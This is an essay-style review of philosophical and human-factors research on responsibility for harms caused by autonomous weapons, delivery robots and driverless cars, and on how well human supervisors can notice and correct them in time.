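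*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct answer to the question of whose reasons count. It discusses software agents, and argues that an agent should track the reasons that come with the role of the person it works for. A professor's agent should protect time for her students because she is their supervisor, whatever she feels like doing that week. Similarly, the shuttle's safety manager has a duty to protect people in the lane, even if her bonus depends on punctuality. Roles can also conflict, as Baum and colleagues accept, so someone still has to decide what to do when that happens.

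### Wood's case for control before use

People who worry about autonomous weapons disagree about when humans have to exercise control. Some, such as Peter Asaro, want a person to decide on each attack shortly before it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't require this, but they doubted that the weapons of 2018 could track the relevant reasons on a confusing battlefield.

Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that a commander can keep meaningful control of a weapon that no one can guide or recall after launch. He describes an anti-tank weapon that finds targets by radar, engine noise and ground vibrations. It can distinguish a tank from a car, but perhaps not from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farms and building sites, or send it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be driving. She can also limit its range, set it to switch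 off after an hour, require several sensors to agree before it fires, and give it a list of markings it must not attack.

If the weapon hits a bulldozer anyway, Wood thinks she is still responsible, because she knew about the risk and accepted it. He compares her to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building the enemy is firing from. The soldier can't control every fragment, and civilians may be inside, but nobody would say he had no control over the grenade. On this view, people stay responsible because they set the rules the weapon follows, even if they don't take part each time it fires.

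Wood calls such weapons "will-extending" because they carry out what a person has already decided. He contrasts them with "will-offloading" systems, and his main example is software that recommends targets for a person to approve. The person is in the loop for every strike, but if she defers to the software, she is no longer making the decisions. Wood doesn't think all such software has this effect, but when it does, the person approving strikes has no more control than the woman with her hand on the wheel of the rental car.

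He also rejects the tracking condition. He argues that a thermostat is under its owner's control even though it can't respond to her moral reason for turning up the heat, which is that a sick colleague is coming. If she forgets to adjust it, she is at fault. The coin toss supports him, since a coin responds to no reasons and the woman who tossed it is still responsible.

But the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the people and surroundings as part of the system, along with the machine. A commander who keeps a crude weapon away from farms therefore improves tracking in much the same way as a town that gives its shuttle a separate lane. They also accept that future weapons could be both highly autonomous and under meaningful human control, if armies used them only for the right kinds of operation.

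Wood's definition of meaningful control sets a low bar. He says that a man who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control of his gun, even though he is using it with gross negligence. The definition keeps the man responsible but doesn't protect bystanders. Wood accepts that meaningful control alone doesn't make using a weapon permissible. His argument assumes that commanders act in good faith and know their weapons well. It also excludes weapons that learn in the field, so it would not cover the robot that learned to edge towards children.

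Competence may be the most demanding of these assumptions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before each use of the weapon. The list includes the weapon's accuracy, whether civilians are nearby, whether the enemy could hack it, and how well its operators are trained. An official procedure can require a general to assess all this without ensuring that she is able to.

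### What control before use leaves out

One objection to autonomous weapons doesn't depend on control. Battaglia distinguishes the autonomy of a moral agent from a machine's ability to operate alone, and thinks the distinction supports the argument that it is wrong to give machines authority over life and death, however advanced they are. Wood would presumably reply that the weapon has no authority, because it decides nothing and only carries out a process that a person started. That answer is more convincing for a weapon that looks for tanks in one field for ten minutes than for one that searches a whole region for days.

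The best reply to Wood is that control before use is real but not enough. Baum and colleagues don't discuss the weapons Wood writes about, but their argument applies to those weapons too. They imagine an agent that manages a professor's diary. Each refusal is reasonable on its own, but over a week the agent turns away mostly students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The professor would have objected if she had seen the pattern, but she hadn't thought to write a rule against it. Baum and colleagues therefore want rules set in advance to specify when the agent must hand a decision back to a person. They also want someone to inspect what the agent did and revise the rules.

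A weapon that no one can reach after launch can't return a decision to a person. It could abort its attack when its sensors disagree, but it can't respond to something that only people elsewhere know. Suppose the two sides agree a ceasefire twenty minutes after launch. The commander no longer wants any tanks destroyed, and the weapon destroys one anyway. She can still be responsible, since she knew at launch that she couldn't call it back. But the weapon has stopped responding to her reasons, which the tracking condition was meant to prevent.

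Wood could point out that an artillery shell can't be recalled either, but a shell lands within minutes, so the commander's reasons for firing have little time to change. The longer a weapon searches on its own, the weaker the comparison becomes, and the more the commander needs a way to call it off.

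## The view that whoever deploys the robot answers for it

Suppose again that a weapon no one can recall destroys a tank after a ceasefire. The commander who launched it no longer wants this, but some philosophers think that hardly affects who must answer for the tank, because handing over a task doesn't hand over responsibility for how it goes. They would likewise say that the delivery company must answer to the parents of the girl with the broken ankle, because it deployed a robot that was still learning on a street with children in it, and earned money from its trips.

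The view is attractive because people already expect owners, employers, parents and commanders to answer for what their dogs, employees, children and soldiers do. But "answering for" a harm can mean deserving blame for it, owing an explanation or owing amends, and few arguments support all three.

### Controlling the risk but not the result

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, grants that responsibility requires control and argues that a commander has some control, even under a strict definition. Under that definition, she controls an outcome if she can give an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not happen in any of them without the order.

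If a commander orders a reliable autonomous aircraft to bomb a certain compound, she controls whether it bombs the compound. If she instead orders it to patrol a large region and attack any legitimate target, she doesn't control whether it bombs a particular lorry, because in a similar situation it might have chosen another target or none. But she does control whether there is an aircraft over the region that may bomb something, which Himmelreich calls a "probabilistic outcome". If the aircraft bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, she is responsible for taking that risk, but not for that particular bombing.

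To address the concern that this is an evasion, Himmelreich imagines a killer who uses a machine to kill one of two people at random. The killer has no control over which of them dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason.

Unlike the killer, who wants someone dead, the commander may mean well. Himmelreich's other example is a mountain rescue leader who sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing that the attempt is dangerous. The climber and a ranger die. The leader may have decided well, but he still has to explain his decision, and perhaps apologise. Whether he also deserves blame depends on things like the evidence he had and the duties of his role.

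Other philosophers reach a similar conclusion by giving up a different assumption. Some say that people can be responsible for outcomes they don't control, either because luck affects what people are responsible for or because the outcome traces back to something they did control. Himmelreich's argument concedes more to those who believe in a responsibility gap, so it should be harder for them to reject.

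But Himmelreich's definition sets a low bar for control. By that definition, anyone who starts a car controls whether there is a car on the road that might hit somebody. Himmelreich does not settle how improbable a result can be and still count as part of the risk someone took. The girl's case depends on that and on how broadly one describes the kind of accident the company could have foreseen.

### Delegating to a robot

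The company that deploys the robot is rarely the only one that made a choice. *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) gives the example of a care home where robots help residents stand up and adapt to each person's preferences. A resident called Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside. The combination makes the robot pull him too hard and fast, wrenching his shoulders and wrists.

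Porter treats this as delegation. The harm traces back to the people on the ground who gave the robot the job and to those who designed it, set its limits and approved it for such work, even though none of them foresaw what happened to Tom. They are therefore the right people to be judged, but they may or may not deserve blame.

Under Porter's strict standard, deployers deserve blame if they were negligent, but also if the robot's purpose didn't justify the risk they imposed on other people. Sparing care workers from heavy lifting might justify a small risk of injury. A similar risk to children would be harder to justify if it only made groceries arrive forty seconds sooner.

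### Owing an answer without being at fault

Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Most people would say the driver doesn't deserve blame, but they would be appalled if he shrugged and called it bad luck. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, concludes that the driver is "strictly" answerable. On Kiener's account, a person must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did everything the duty required.

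Kiener builds on the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason doesn't vanish when someone fails to act on it. A father who can't take his children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. Similarly, the driver had a reason not to hit the child. He can no longer act on it, so the next best thing is to tell the parents what happened, what precautions he took and that he is sorry. This answer can be short, but if he refuses to give one, he adds disrespect to the harm he has done.

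Kiener presents this as the best explanation of such cases, not as a proof. The philosopher David Shoemaker, for example, denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident doesn't reflect badly on his judgment. But even if Shoemaker is right about the word "answerable", the driver seems to owe the parents something.

The delivery company is in a similar position. It can show the girl's parents that its engineers were careful, which may clear the engineers of blame, but their care doesn't excuse the company from meeting the parents.

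Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020) that ordinary practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cope with such cases. People can judge someone's character, ask for their reasons, or blame and penalise them. The girl's parents may find nobody whose character deserves criticism, but they can still ask why the robot was learning near a school and insist that the company change it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks nothing can be done without blame, but it is less convincing to parents who want to blame someone and have good reasons to think nobody deserves it.

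### When many people are responsible

Kiener argues that the trouble with AI is an "abundance" of responsible people. He imagines a self-driving car whose software, designed by Carol, speeds up when the road looks clear, but sometimes mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash.

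Carol owes no less because Dan is also responsible, since responsibility isn't a fixed amount to be divided between them. A smaller contribution to the harm may make the duty to explain it less pressing, but doesn't remove that duty. Kiener excludes only people whose work played no part in causing the harm, such as the designer of a faulty backup system that never switched on.

The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) has a more demanding idea of shared responsibility. In one of his examples, an analyst studies drone images and decides that a man is burying a bomb, and an operator then fires. The operator wouldn't fire without the analyst's report, and the analyst wouldn't send it without expecting the operator to act on it. They also share the aim of killing the man only if they know he is laying a bomb. Miller therefore holds each of them individually responsible for the killing, jointly with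 the other. When a weapon is unpredictable, he holds the politicians and commanders who knowingly deploy it responsible for the harm, along with any designers, manufacturers and operators who knew about the problem.

Miller's account fits a drone crew better than it fits Carol and Dan, who have never met and share no aim beyond wanting the car to work. Most robots on the street come from long supply chains, so Kiener's looser account probably covers more of the people involved.

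The best objection to both is practical. If forty people each owe the girl's parents an explanation, each may assume that someone else will give it. Kiener himself thinks the real challenge is dealing with so many responsible people. Miller's answer is to redesign jobs. An institution can create new duties, as an army does when it makes one commander the link between analysts and operators and holds her responsible for the result. The delivery company could name a manager who must read every complaint and can take the fleet off the street the same day. Everyone else would still owe as much, but the school would know whom to ring. Such an arrangement is much harder to make between a company and a software supplier on another continent.

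### Dogs, employees, children and soldiers

Those who hold the deployer responsible often point out that people have always answered for others whose behaviour they don't fully control. The strength of this argument depends on what the person who answers can do before the other acts.

| Who answers for whom | Selecting | Training | Restraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handler for a dog | Picks a suitable animal | Obedience training | Lead, muzzle, fence |
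| Employer for an employee | Interviews, references, trial period | Instruction on the job | Rules, supervision, dismissal |
| Parent for a child | Almost none | Years of upbringing | Close watch at first, then less each year |
| Commander for a soldier | Decides who gets which task | Drill, and teaching in the laws of war | Orders, rules on the use of force, military courts |
| Company for a robot | Tests several versions and releases one | Retraining and simulation | Speed limits, permitted areas, recall |

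In *Should We Ban Killer Robots?*, Deane Baker compares autonomous weapons to dogs. *What is meant by "an accountability gap"?*, a training page for British defence researchers, develops the comparison. Suppose you are looking after a new neighbour's dog and it bites the postman. You have to answer for the bite because you were in charge of the dog, and you could have kept it on a short lead or in a walled garden. Your neighbour also has to answer for it if he knew the dog hated postmen and didn't tell you. The authorities may have the dog destroyed, but to protect the public, not to punish it.

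The comparison with a dog is probably the best of the four, because a dog chooses its own actions and nobody thinks it deserves blame. A shop that rents a delivery robot is much like the dog-sitter with the note. But people have lived with dogs for thousands of years, and most can tell when one is about to bite. They have no such experience with a robot, and an update can change how it behaves overnight. The same update may also go to the whole fleet, whereas one dog's bad habits stay with that dog. The comparison is also a better argument that the deployer should explain what happened and compensate the victim than that the deployer deserves blame. If a gentle dog bites someone without warning, its owner should apologise and pay the doctor, but she may have done nothing wrong.

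Vicarious responsibility means that one person answers for what another did, and the usual example is an employer's responsibility for an employee. The employer chose the employee, set the work and profits from it, and the same is true of a company with a robot. IEET points out that law has long had rules for people who direct the actions of others. Writers on robots have made too little use of these rules.

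But an employer normally answers for an employee's wrongdoing, such as careless driving. A robot can't be careless in that sense, so someone has to decide what counts as bad driving by a robot. They might ask whether a human courier who did the same thing would have been careless. A courier can also explain himself, refuse a stupid order and take some of the blame. When a robot replaces him, fewer people share the responsibility, and the company loses someone who might have prevented the accident.

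Sparrow excused programmers by comparing them to parents, but this comparison works less well. Parents stop answering for their children when the children grow up and can answer for themselves, whereas nobody takes over responsibility in this way when a robot leaves the factory. A robot's makers can also test several versions, keep the safest, and recall robots already in use, which parents can't do with children.

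Commanders have the heaviest responsibility of the four. Himmelreich quotes a US Army regulation that makes them responsible for "everything their command does or fails to do". Schulzke (2013) argues that the chain of command already divides responsibility between people at different levels, and can do the same for autonomous weapons. According to The Strategy Bridge's *Warbot Ethics*, commanders decide how much freedom to give subordinates based on the mission, the subordinates' abilities, the risks, the area and how many civilians are present. A commander could use the same factors to decide how much freedom to give a machine.

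A commander trusts a soldier with freedom partly because he understands why he must spare civilians, and because he may face trial if he doesn't. Miller argues that a machine can only follow stand-ins for moral rules. For example, it might shoot only at two-legged figures that carry weapons, wear a certain shade of blue and have nobody close by. The machine will follow that rule even when a soldier would see that the rule no longer serves its purpose. Comparing the machine to a soldier is therefore a good reason to hold the commander responsible for it, but only weakly supports giving it as much freedom.

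Miller goes further and would prohibit weapons that no one can override once they are active. He would allow automatic defences against a mass attack, when a commander can't judge each target but can decide whether to start the defence and when to stop it. The commander would answer for both decisions.

### Paying for harm and deserving blame

Suppose the delivery company buys insurance, adds a few pence to the price of each delivery and pays the girl's medical bills within a week. Nobody there has admitted doing anything wrong, and perhaps nobody did anything wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that looking only at who must pay overlooks much of what makes responsibility valuable. For example, the parents can receive the insurance payment without learning why the robot moved towards their daughter.

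Some philosophers think people could close the responsibility gap by volunteering to take responsibility. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a person accept blame in advance for what a robot does. Kiener (2022) asks in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?* whether people could take responsibility simply by saying so.

A promise of this kind can create a duty to explain and make amends, much as someone who guarantees a friend's loan has to repay it if the friend doesn't. It is harder to see how a promise could make anyone deserve blame. If the company paid a junior clerk to accept blame for the whole fleet, the parents would have someone to blame, but he would deserve it no more than before he signed. The arguments for holding deployers responsible are therefore strong when they concern explanations and amends, but blame still requires that someone was careless, meant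 harm or took a risk that the robot's purpose didn't justify.

### Would a gap matter?

Some harm remains for which nobody deserves blame, but Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, doubts that this responsibility gap is worth worrying about. He starts with an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to reduce its risks, and it injures bystanders. She is plainly to blame, even though the vehicle was autonomous and she couldn't predict what it would do. A gap can therefore arise only if everyone took reasonable care and meant no harm. Königs challenges those who believe in the gap to describe conduct that would deserve blame if an ordinary machine did the damage, but not if an autonomous one did.

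This also answers the fear that a gap would make companies careless. Careless people would still deserve blame, and it would be fair to make them pay or to punish them, so they would have the usual reasons to take care. That reply is sound in principle, but it relies on outsiders who can tell a careful company from a careless one, which is difficult if only the company understands its software.

Königs is less convincing about respect. Sparrow thinks an army treats its enemies like vermin if no one is responsible for their deaths. Königs replies that it could show respect in other ways, such as building monuments or holding a minute's silence. A widow who wants to know why a machine killed her husband might reasonably find a monument a poor substitute for an answer. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* also considers the victims' side, asking how they can make sense of what happened to them.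 They may need something closer to Kiener's explanation and apology than to a culprit.

Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), objects that a responsibility gap is a problem by definition, just as a calamity is bad by definition. Königs had anticipated this objection and answered that if "gap" implies a problem, he would say there are no gaps. Champagne accepts that this would be consistent, so their disagreement on this point is mostly about what the word "gap" means.

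Champagne also argues that a truly autonomous robot breaks the causal link between its maker and its actions, so nobody can "foresee and limit" what it does. He compares such a robot to a revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are cartoon cowboys that choose their own direction. If the robot murdered people, he says, it would make no difference whether Disney or the Taliban had built it.

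That is hard to believe of any robot that learns, because what its makers reward affects what it does, as it did with the delivery robot. Even if bullets did choose their own direction, someone who knew this and fired them into a crowd would be to blame. Champagne partly agrees, since he suggests that people should refuse to release such robots, or demand answers from whoever releases them.

In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue that there are no responsibility gaps, because a harm is either blameless or the indirect fault of people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the debate should have focused instead on whether the machine's risk is morally acceptable. If it isn't, there is a "control gap". In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) describe this as a mismatch between the causal control an agent exercises and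 the moral control it should have or imitate.

The robot that edged towards the girl had plenty of causal control, since it could make her step back, but it had nothing that did the job of a careful person's concern about the kerb behind her. An inspector could have found this control gap the day before the accident, when there was no harm to blame anyone for. The company could then have changed the software, kept the robot away from the school, or asked someone to watch it, provided that person could step in before the girl reached the edge of the pavement. This is an advantage of looking for control gaps over asking afterwards who was responsible, although it doesn't tell the girl's parents who owes them an answer.

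## Whether a supervisor can notice and correct a robot in time

A worker watching the delivery robot outside the school might have stopped it before the girl stepped off the kerb. The worker would have had to be looking at that moment, realise that the robot was edging forwards, and press the button within a second or two. People who think control is lost expect her to fail, while those who think control lies in goals and limits reply that a well-designed robot should rarely need her to react quickly. Psychologists have run experiments on this kind of monitoring since the 1940s.

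### The hardest cases and the least practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about industrial plants and flight decks, but its argument applies almost unchanged to robots. Designers regard the human operator as unreliable, so they automate as much of the job as they can. That leaves the operator with the tasks they couldn't automate, which tend to be the hardest, and without the easy work that used to keep her in practice.

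Seven US driverless-vehicle companies sent replies to Senator Edward Markey in 2026, published in one file that begins with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026). One of the companies, Motional, wrote that about 90% of its remote workers' interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles. Its cars have since learned to get around most of these, and the share is now about 6%, so the cases the workers still handle are presumably more unusual.

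Bainbridge described how an experienced plant operator changes a setting smoothly in a few moves, while a novice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time only watching may perform like a novice when she takes over. By then something has probably gone wrong, so she needs more skill than usual.

A supervisor also needs to know what has been happening before she steps in. Operators who ran industrial plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A remote worker who opens a video feed from a stranded self-driving car has no such preparation.

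An operator can't check a computer's decisions as it makes them if the computer is faster than she is and takes more into account. She can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, although the engineers may have automated the job because human judgement wasn't good enough. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task". Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If one of a delivery robot's motors is getting weaker, the software may steer slightly against the drift to keep the robot straight, and the operator will see nothing unusual until the software can't correct any further.

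### Watching for something that hardly ever happens

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators missed more German submarines the longer they watched their screens, even though they were thoroughly trained and had good reason to try hard. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, the Royal Air Force asked for research into the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth carried it out.

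Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes a test in which volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank white face, one step per second. The pointer skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, and the volunteers had to report each skip. Some did this for two hours without a break. The share of skips they caught fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then declined more slowly. Later studies with other tasks found that the decline is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and that at least half of it happens in the first 15.

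A half-hour break restored performance completely. A telephone call also helped, but the caller told the volunteers to try harder, so it isn't clear whether the message or the interruption made the difference. Warning other volunteers in advance about a supposed danger period had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of some 75 years of this research, reports that Mackworth also reduced the decline by telling people how well they were doing.

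Psychologists still disagree about why people miss more signals the longer they keep watch. People may become worse at telling a signal from its background, or they may see it just as well but become more reluctant to report it. They may also look away or daydream. The cause matters for overseeing robots because a worker who hesitates to press stop may need reassurance that false alarms are acceptable, whereas one who has stopped looking needs a break or a loud noise. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology and its cause an open question.

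A supervisor's screen is more interesting than Mackworth's clock, but that may or may not help the supervisor keep noticing signals. In one experiment, people who watched three displays at once performed worse from the first signal onward. In others, people who watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours showed little or no decline, but they missed many signals throughout.

The rarity of real failures is probably a bigger difference. People detect signals less accurately when they are rarer, and Mackworth's volunteers had 36 an hour. If a delivery robot makes one dangerous mistake in 5,000 trips and a worker watches 20 trips a day, she will have to catch one mistake about every 250 working days, or roughly one a year. If engineers make the robot ten times safer, she will have to catch about one a decade.

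### Trusting a machine that is usually right

People also stop checking a machine because it keeps being right, which researchers call complacency. Bainbridge noted that operators don't monitor automation effectively after it has worked well for a long time. To keep operators alert, managers sometimes made them write down readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) tested how far people rely on a vehicle's reports of its own status. They asked 24 people to watch videos from three, five, seven or nine automated vehicles for 15 minutes at a time, and to call a separate remote driver if a vehicle was stuck. Each vehicle displayed a message, such as that it had stopped in congestion, and a coloured border that turned amber after the vehicle had been still for ten seconds. Participants called the driver 92% of the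 time when the message was a request for help, and left the vehicle alone 94% of the time when it wasn't.

A supervisor who follows the vehicle's message is a poor safeguard when the vehicle is wrong about its own situation, though following it is sensible when the vehicle is right. The amber border had a similar effect. When Bogg and Birrell left it out, participants called for help more often, whether or not the vehicle needed it. The border seems to have reassured people that the vehicle knew it had stopped, even when they should have stepped in.

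Approving a machine's plans can become as automatic as watching it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) discusses "approval fatigue", in which people who oversee software agents stop reading the requests they approve. It also cites experienced programmers who treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. This is a position paper about software, but a worker who approves a robot's routes all day has a similar job.

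Boredom makes it harder for a supervisor to notice and correct a robot in time. Bainbridge considered monitoring one of the worst types of job because it is very boring and very responsible, with no chance to build the skills that the responsibility requires. In *Exploring Remote Operation of Heavy Vehicles* (2023), 15 people supervised ten simulated trucks and had trouble staying attentive, keeping track of the situation and becoming actively involved again. A study of that size can show that these problems exist, but not how common they are among professional supervisors.

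### Taking over is faster than understanding

Even if an alarm gets the supervisor's attention, the supervisor still needs time to respond. The best data on response time come from drivers whose car drives itself and then hands back control. In a meta-analysis of 129 studies, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over. They were slower if they had been using a handheld device, and faster if the situation was urgent or the warning included a sound or vibration.

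Researchers often give drivers only a few seconds to take over from an automated car. *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* gave them five seconds' notice, because earlier studies had found that this was long enough to begin a response. *Highly automated driving* gave them eight seconds to press a pedal, turn the wheel or push a button.

Experiments described in the review *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* suggest that drivers need much longer to work out where the other cars are than to grab the wheel. In one, people watched videos of a three-lane road and then reproduced the positions of the cars. They needed 7 to 20 seconds of video to do this well, and 20 seconds or more to judge the other cars' speeds relative to their own. In other studies, drivers took around 8 seconds to notice hidden or developing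 hazards, and about 12 to feel safe enough to take over.

These people were watching a road as if from inside a car, whereas a remote worker sees it through cameras and can't feel the car brake or skid. Mutzenich (2022) concludes that remote operators will inevitably be less aware of the situation than someone in the vehicle. Under British guidelines, they are still expected to match a safety driver's awareness and response time, which looks very hard for someone who joins halfway through a problem.

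### What simulators leave out

Nearly all of these figures come from people who knew they were in an experiment. They expected something to happen, and nobody would get hurt if they missed it. With nine vehicles on the screen, Bogg and Birrell's participants saw almost one event a minute designed to make them consider stepping in. Real supervisors may wait months for an emergency, so people are probably more alert in simulators than they would be at work.

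Most participants in short experiments are volunteers with at most an hour's practice, and a professional who has handled thousands of requests may be much faster. Such experiments also can't show how her skills change over a year, or whether she hesitates to stop a car because her employer complains about unnecessary stops.

The test equipment also differs from real equipment. In *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, 15 people took over a simulated car through the console of a surgical robot, chosen to restrict their view. The researchers measured awareness partly by freezing the simulation and asking questions, which no one can do on a street. Tests with real vehicles are rarer and usually small. *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026) describes one with a full-size vehicle and 18 participants, and lists earlier full-size tests, several of which have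 no reported number of participants.

### How far a car travels before help arrives

A remote supervisor also has to wait for the picture to reach her and for her command to travel back. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey compared the delays that companies reported. At 30 miles per hour, a car covers 13.4 metres every second. The table shows how far it would go during each round-trip signal delay, not counting the time the supervisor needs to think.

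| Company | Reported one-way delay | Distance during a round trip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 2.7–3.8 m |
| Waymo, workers in the US | 150 ms | 4.0 m |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back | 5.1 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 5.4 m |
| Waymo, workers in the Philippines | 250 ms | 6.7 m |
| Zoox, worst case | 333 ms | 8.9 m |
| May Mobility, worst case | 500 ms | 13.4 m |

Aurora and Tesla gave neither an average nor a worst case. Waymo's figures are medians, so half of its messages take longer.

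The full distance also includes how far the robot travels while the supervisor responds. The next table uses the shortest and longest round trips above, 0.2 and 1 second. The one-second response time is an assumption for a person who is already watching with her finger on the button. The other response times come from the experiments on drivers.

| What the supervisor does | Her response time | Distance with a 0.2 s round trip | Distance with a 1 s round trip |
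| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Presses stop, already watching | 1 s | 16 m | 27 m |
| Takes over after a warning | 2.7 s | 39 m | 50 m |
| Recognises a developing hazard | 8 s | 110 m | 121 m |
| Feels safe enough to take over | 12 s | 164 m | 174 m |

The car then needs about another 13 metres to stop if it brakes hard on a dry road. In every row, a remote supervisor would be too late to stop the car from hitting a child who runs out 20 metres ahead.

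Most of the distance a car travels during the delay is due to the worker's response time rather than the network. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey criticises Waymo for using workers in the Philippines, partly because of the longer delay. Using workers in Arizona instead would save 0.2 seconds per round trip, or 2.7 metres of travel. That could save a life if the workers were steering, and the senator's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. But Waymo's workers only give advice, and nobody has established what delay would make that dangerous. Waymo wrote that its cars receive advice "a matter of seconds" after requesting it, including the time the worker needs to read the request and answer, so the network accounts for only a small part of the wait.

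Whether a supervisor can stop a robot in time also depends heavily on the robot's speed. A delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels about 2.3 metres during a half-second round-trip signal delay and a one-second human response. A worker who is already watching has a reasonable chance of stopping it, but if she needs eight seconds to see what is wrong and respond, it will travel nearly 13 metres.

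### Decisions that can wait

The companies have designed their remote assistance around these limits. In its reply to the senator, Waymo says its requests for advice aren't meant to help a car avoid collisions as they develop. Motional's workers mostly help cars that are standing still or moving very slowly. If nobody answers a request from one of Aurora's trucks, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre on its own, such as leaving the motorway lane.

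Tesla does let its workers drive a car remotely as a last resort, but only starting from a standstill and at no more than 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a tool that moves a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but by February 2026 it had used the tool only in training. The companies have an interest in playing down how much they depend on people, and none would tell the senator how often its workers step in. Still, given the distances above, they have good reason not to rely on a remote worker in an emergency.

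A supervisor can do well at tasks where the robot can safely wait for her. With driverless cars, for example, she can choose another route when a street is closed, allow a stopped car to cross a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, or work out how to free a car that is stuck. She can also call back the whole fleet if fog is coming, before any car has a problem.

The street may change while a supervisor is deciding whether a car should proceed. She can safely permit the car to pass a lorry, but the car has to choose the moment. In an example from Waymo, a worker suggested a path and the car waited because its software had spotted a cyclist about to cross that path. A supervisor's advice can also be wrong, as when a Waymo car in Austin passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker's mistake.

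The machine has to brake and swerve in emergencies, keep to its lane, and reach a minimal risk condition if the connection fails. Bainbridge wrote that industrial plants likewise need a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within seconds. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she wrote, they shouldn't build the plant.

In some emergencies, a robot can wait for a person to decide what it should do next. In San Francisco, a Cruise car stopped, then dragged a woman as it pulled over. A person who checked the scene before the car moved again might have prevented the dragging. A car stopped in fast traffic may not be able to wait for that check, so engineers have to decide in advance when moving is riskier than staying put.

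This division of work fails when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong decision, because the car then sends no request. Bainbridge asked who would notice when the alarm system had failed. A supervisor who watches all the time might notice the error, but the experiments suggest she often wouldn't, and the Tempe crash happened with a safety driver in the car.

### Remedies tested in 2025 and 2026

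Showing people more of what the sensors detect seems to help. In *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance*, Schrank, Kaas and colleagues (2026) asked 37 drivers to decide when a simulated vehicle could turn left at a busy junction, with and without fog. The display sometimes drew boxes around the relevant road users, which helped make up for the fog. The boxes had the same effect in an experiment the year before, where they also reduced collisions and improved people's awareness of the scene.

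Software that draws boxes around people can't mark a child it has missed, and a worker who has learned to look for boxes may be less likely to see her than one working without them. To test this, researchers would have to leave out a box now and then and count how many people notice.

Schrank and colleagues also compared a driver's view with a view from behind and above the vehicle and one from directly overhead. The view affected how quickly people decided, but none was best for everything. Distances are easier to judge from above, while objects are easier to recognise from a driver's view. A display that changes with the task may therefore be better than a single fixed view.

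The way a supervisor gives instructions can also affect how many requests for help she resolves. In *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025), 23 people helped simulated vehicles past road works, with up to four requests at once. Participants preferred planning a path for the vehicle, and they resolved the fewest requests when they had to guide its trajectory. This suggests that a supervisor does better if she decides where the vehicle should go and leaves more of the driving to its software.

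The amber border in Bogg and Birrell's study reduced unnecessary calls for help, but also some that were probably needed. They suggest that a vehicle should display a reassuring message when it is working as expected and no message when it is uncertain. This could work if the vehicle can detect its own uncertainty. More than half of the unnecessary calls came while passengers were getting in or out, and participants said they couldn't tell how that was going, so a camera inside the vehicle might prevent many of these calls.

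Breaks are the remedy with the longest record, though companies schedule them very differently. May Mobility gives its remote workers ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, with lunch and other breaks away from their desks. Mackworth's half-hour limit applies to anyone whose job is to watch a robot and wait for it to make a mistake, but not directly to these workers, who mainly answer requests.

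None of this restores the skills that automation takes away. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand briefly in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't possible. Mitchell and colleagues propose similar measures for software agents, such as job rotation and training, but haven't tested them. Practice with frequent failures seems promising, because people who first learn to watch for common signals later do better at spotting rare ones. Waymo trains its workers on recordings of real events and makes them requalify every six months, which should prepare them for problems its cars have already had. Nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies for dealing with new ones.

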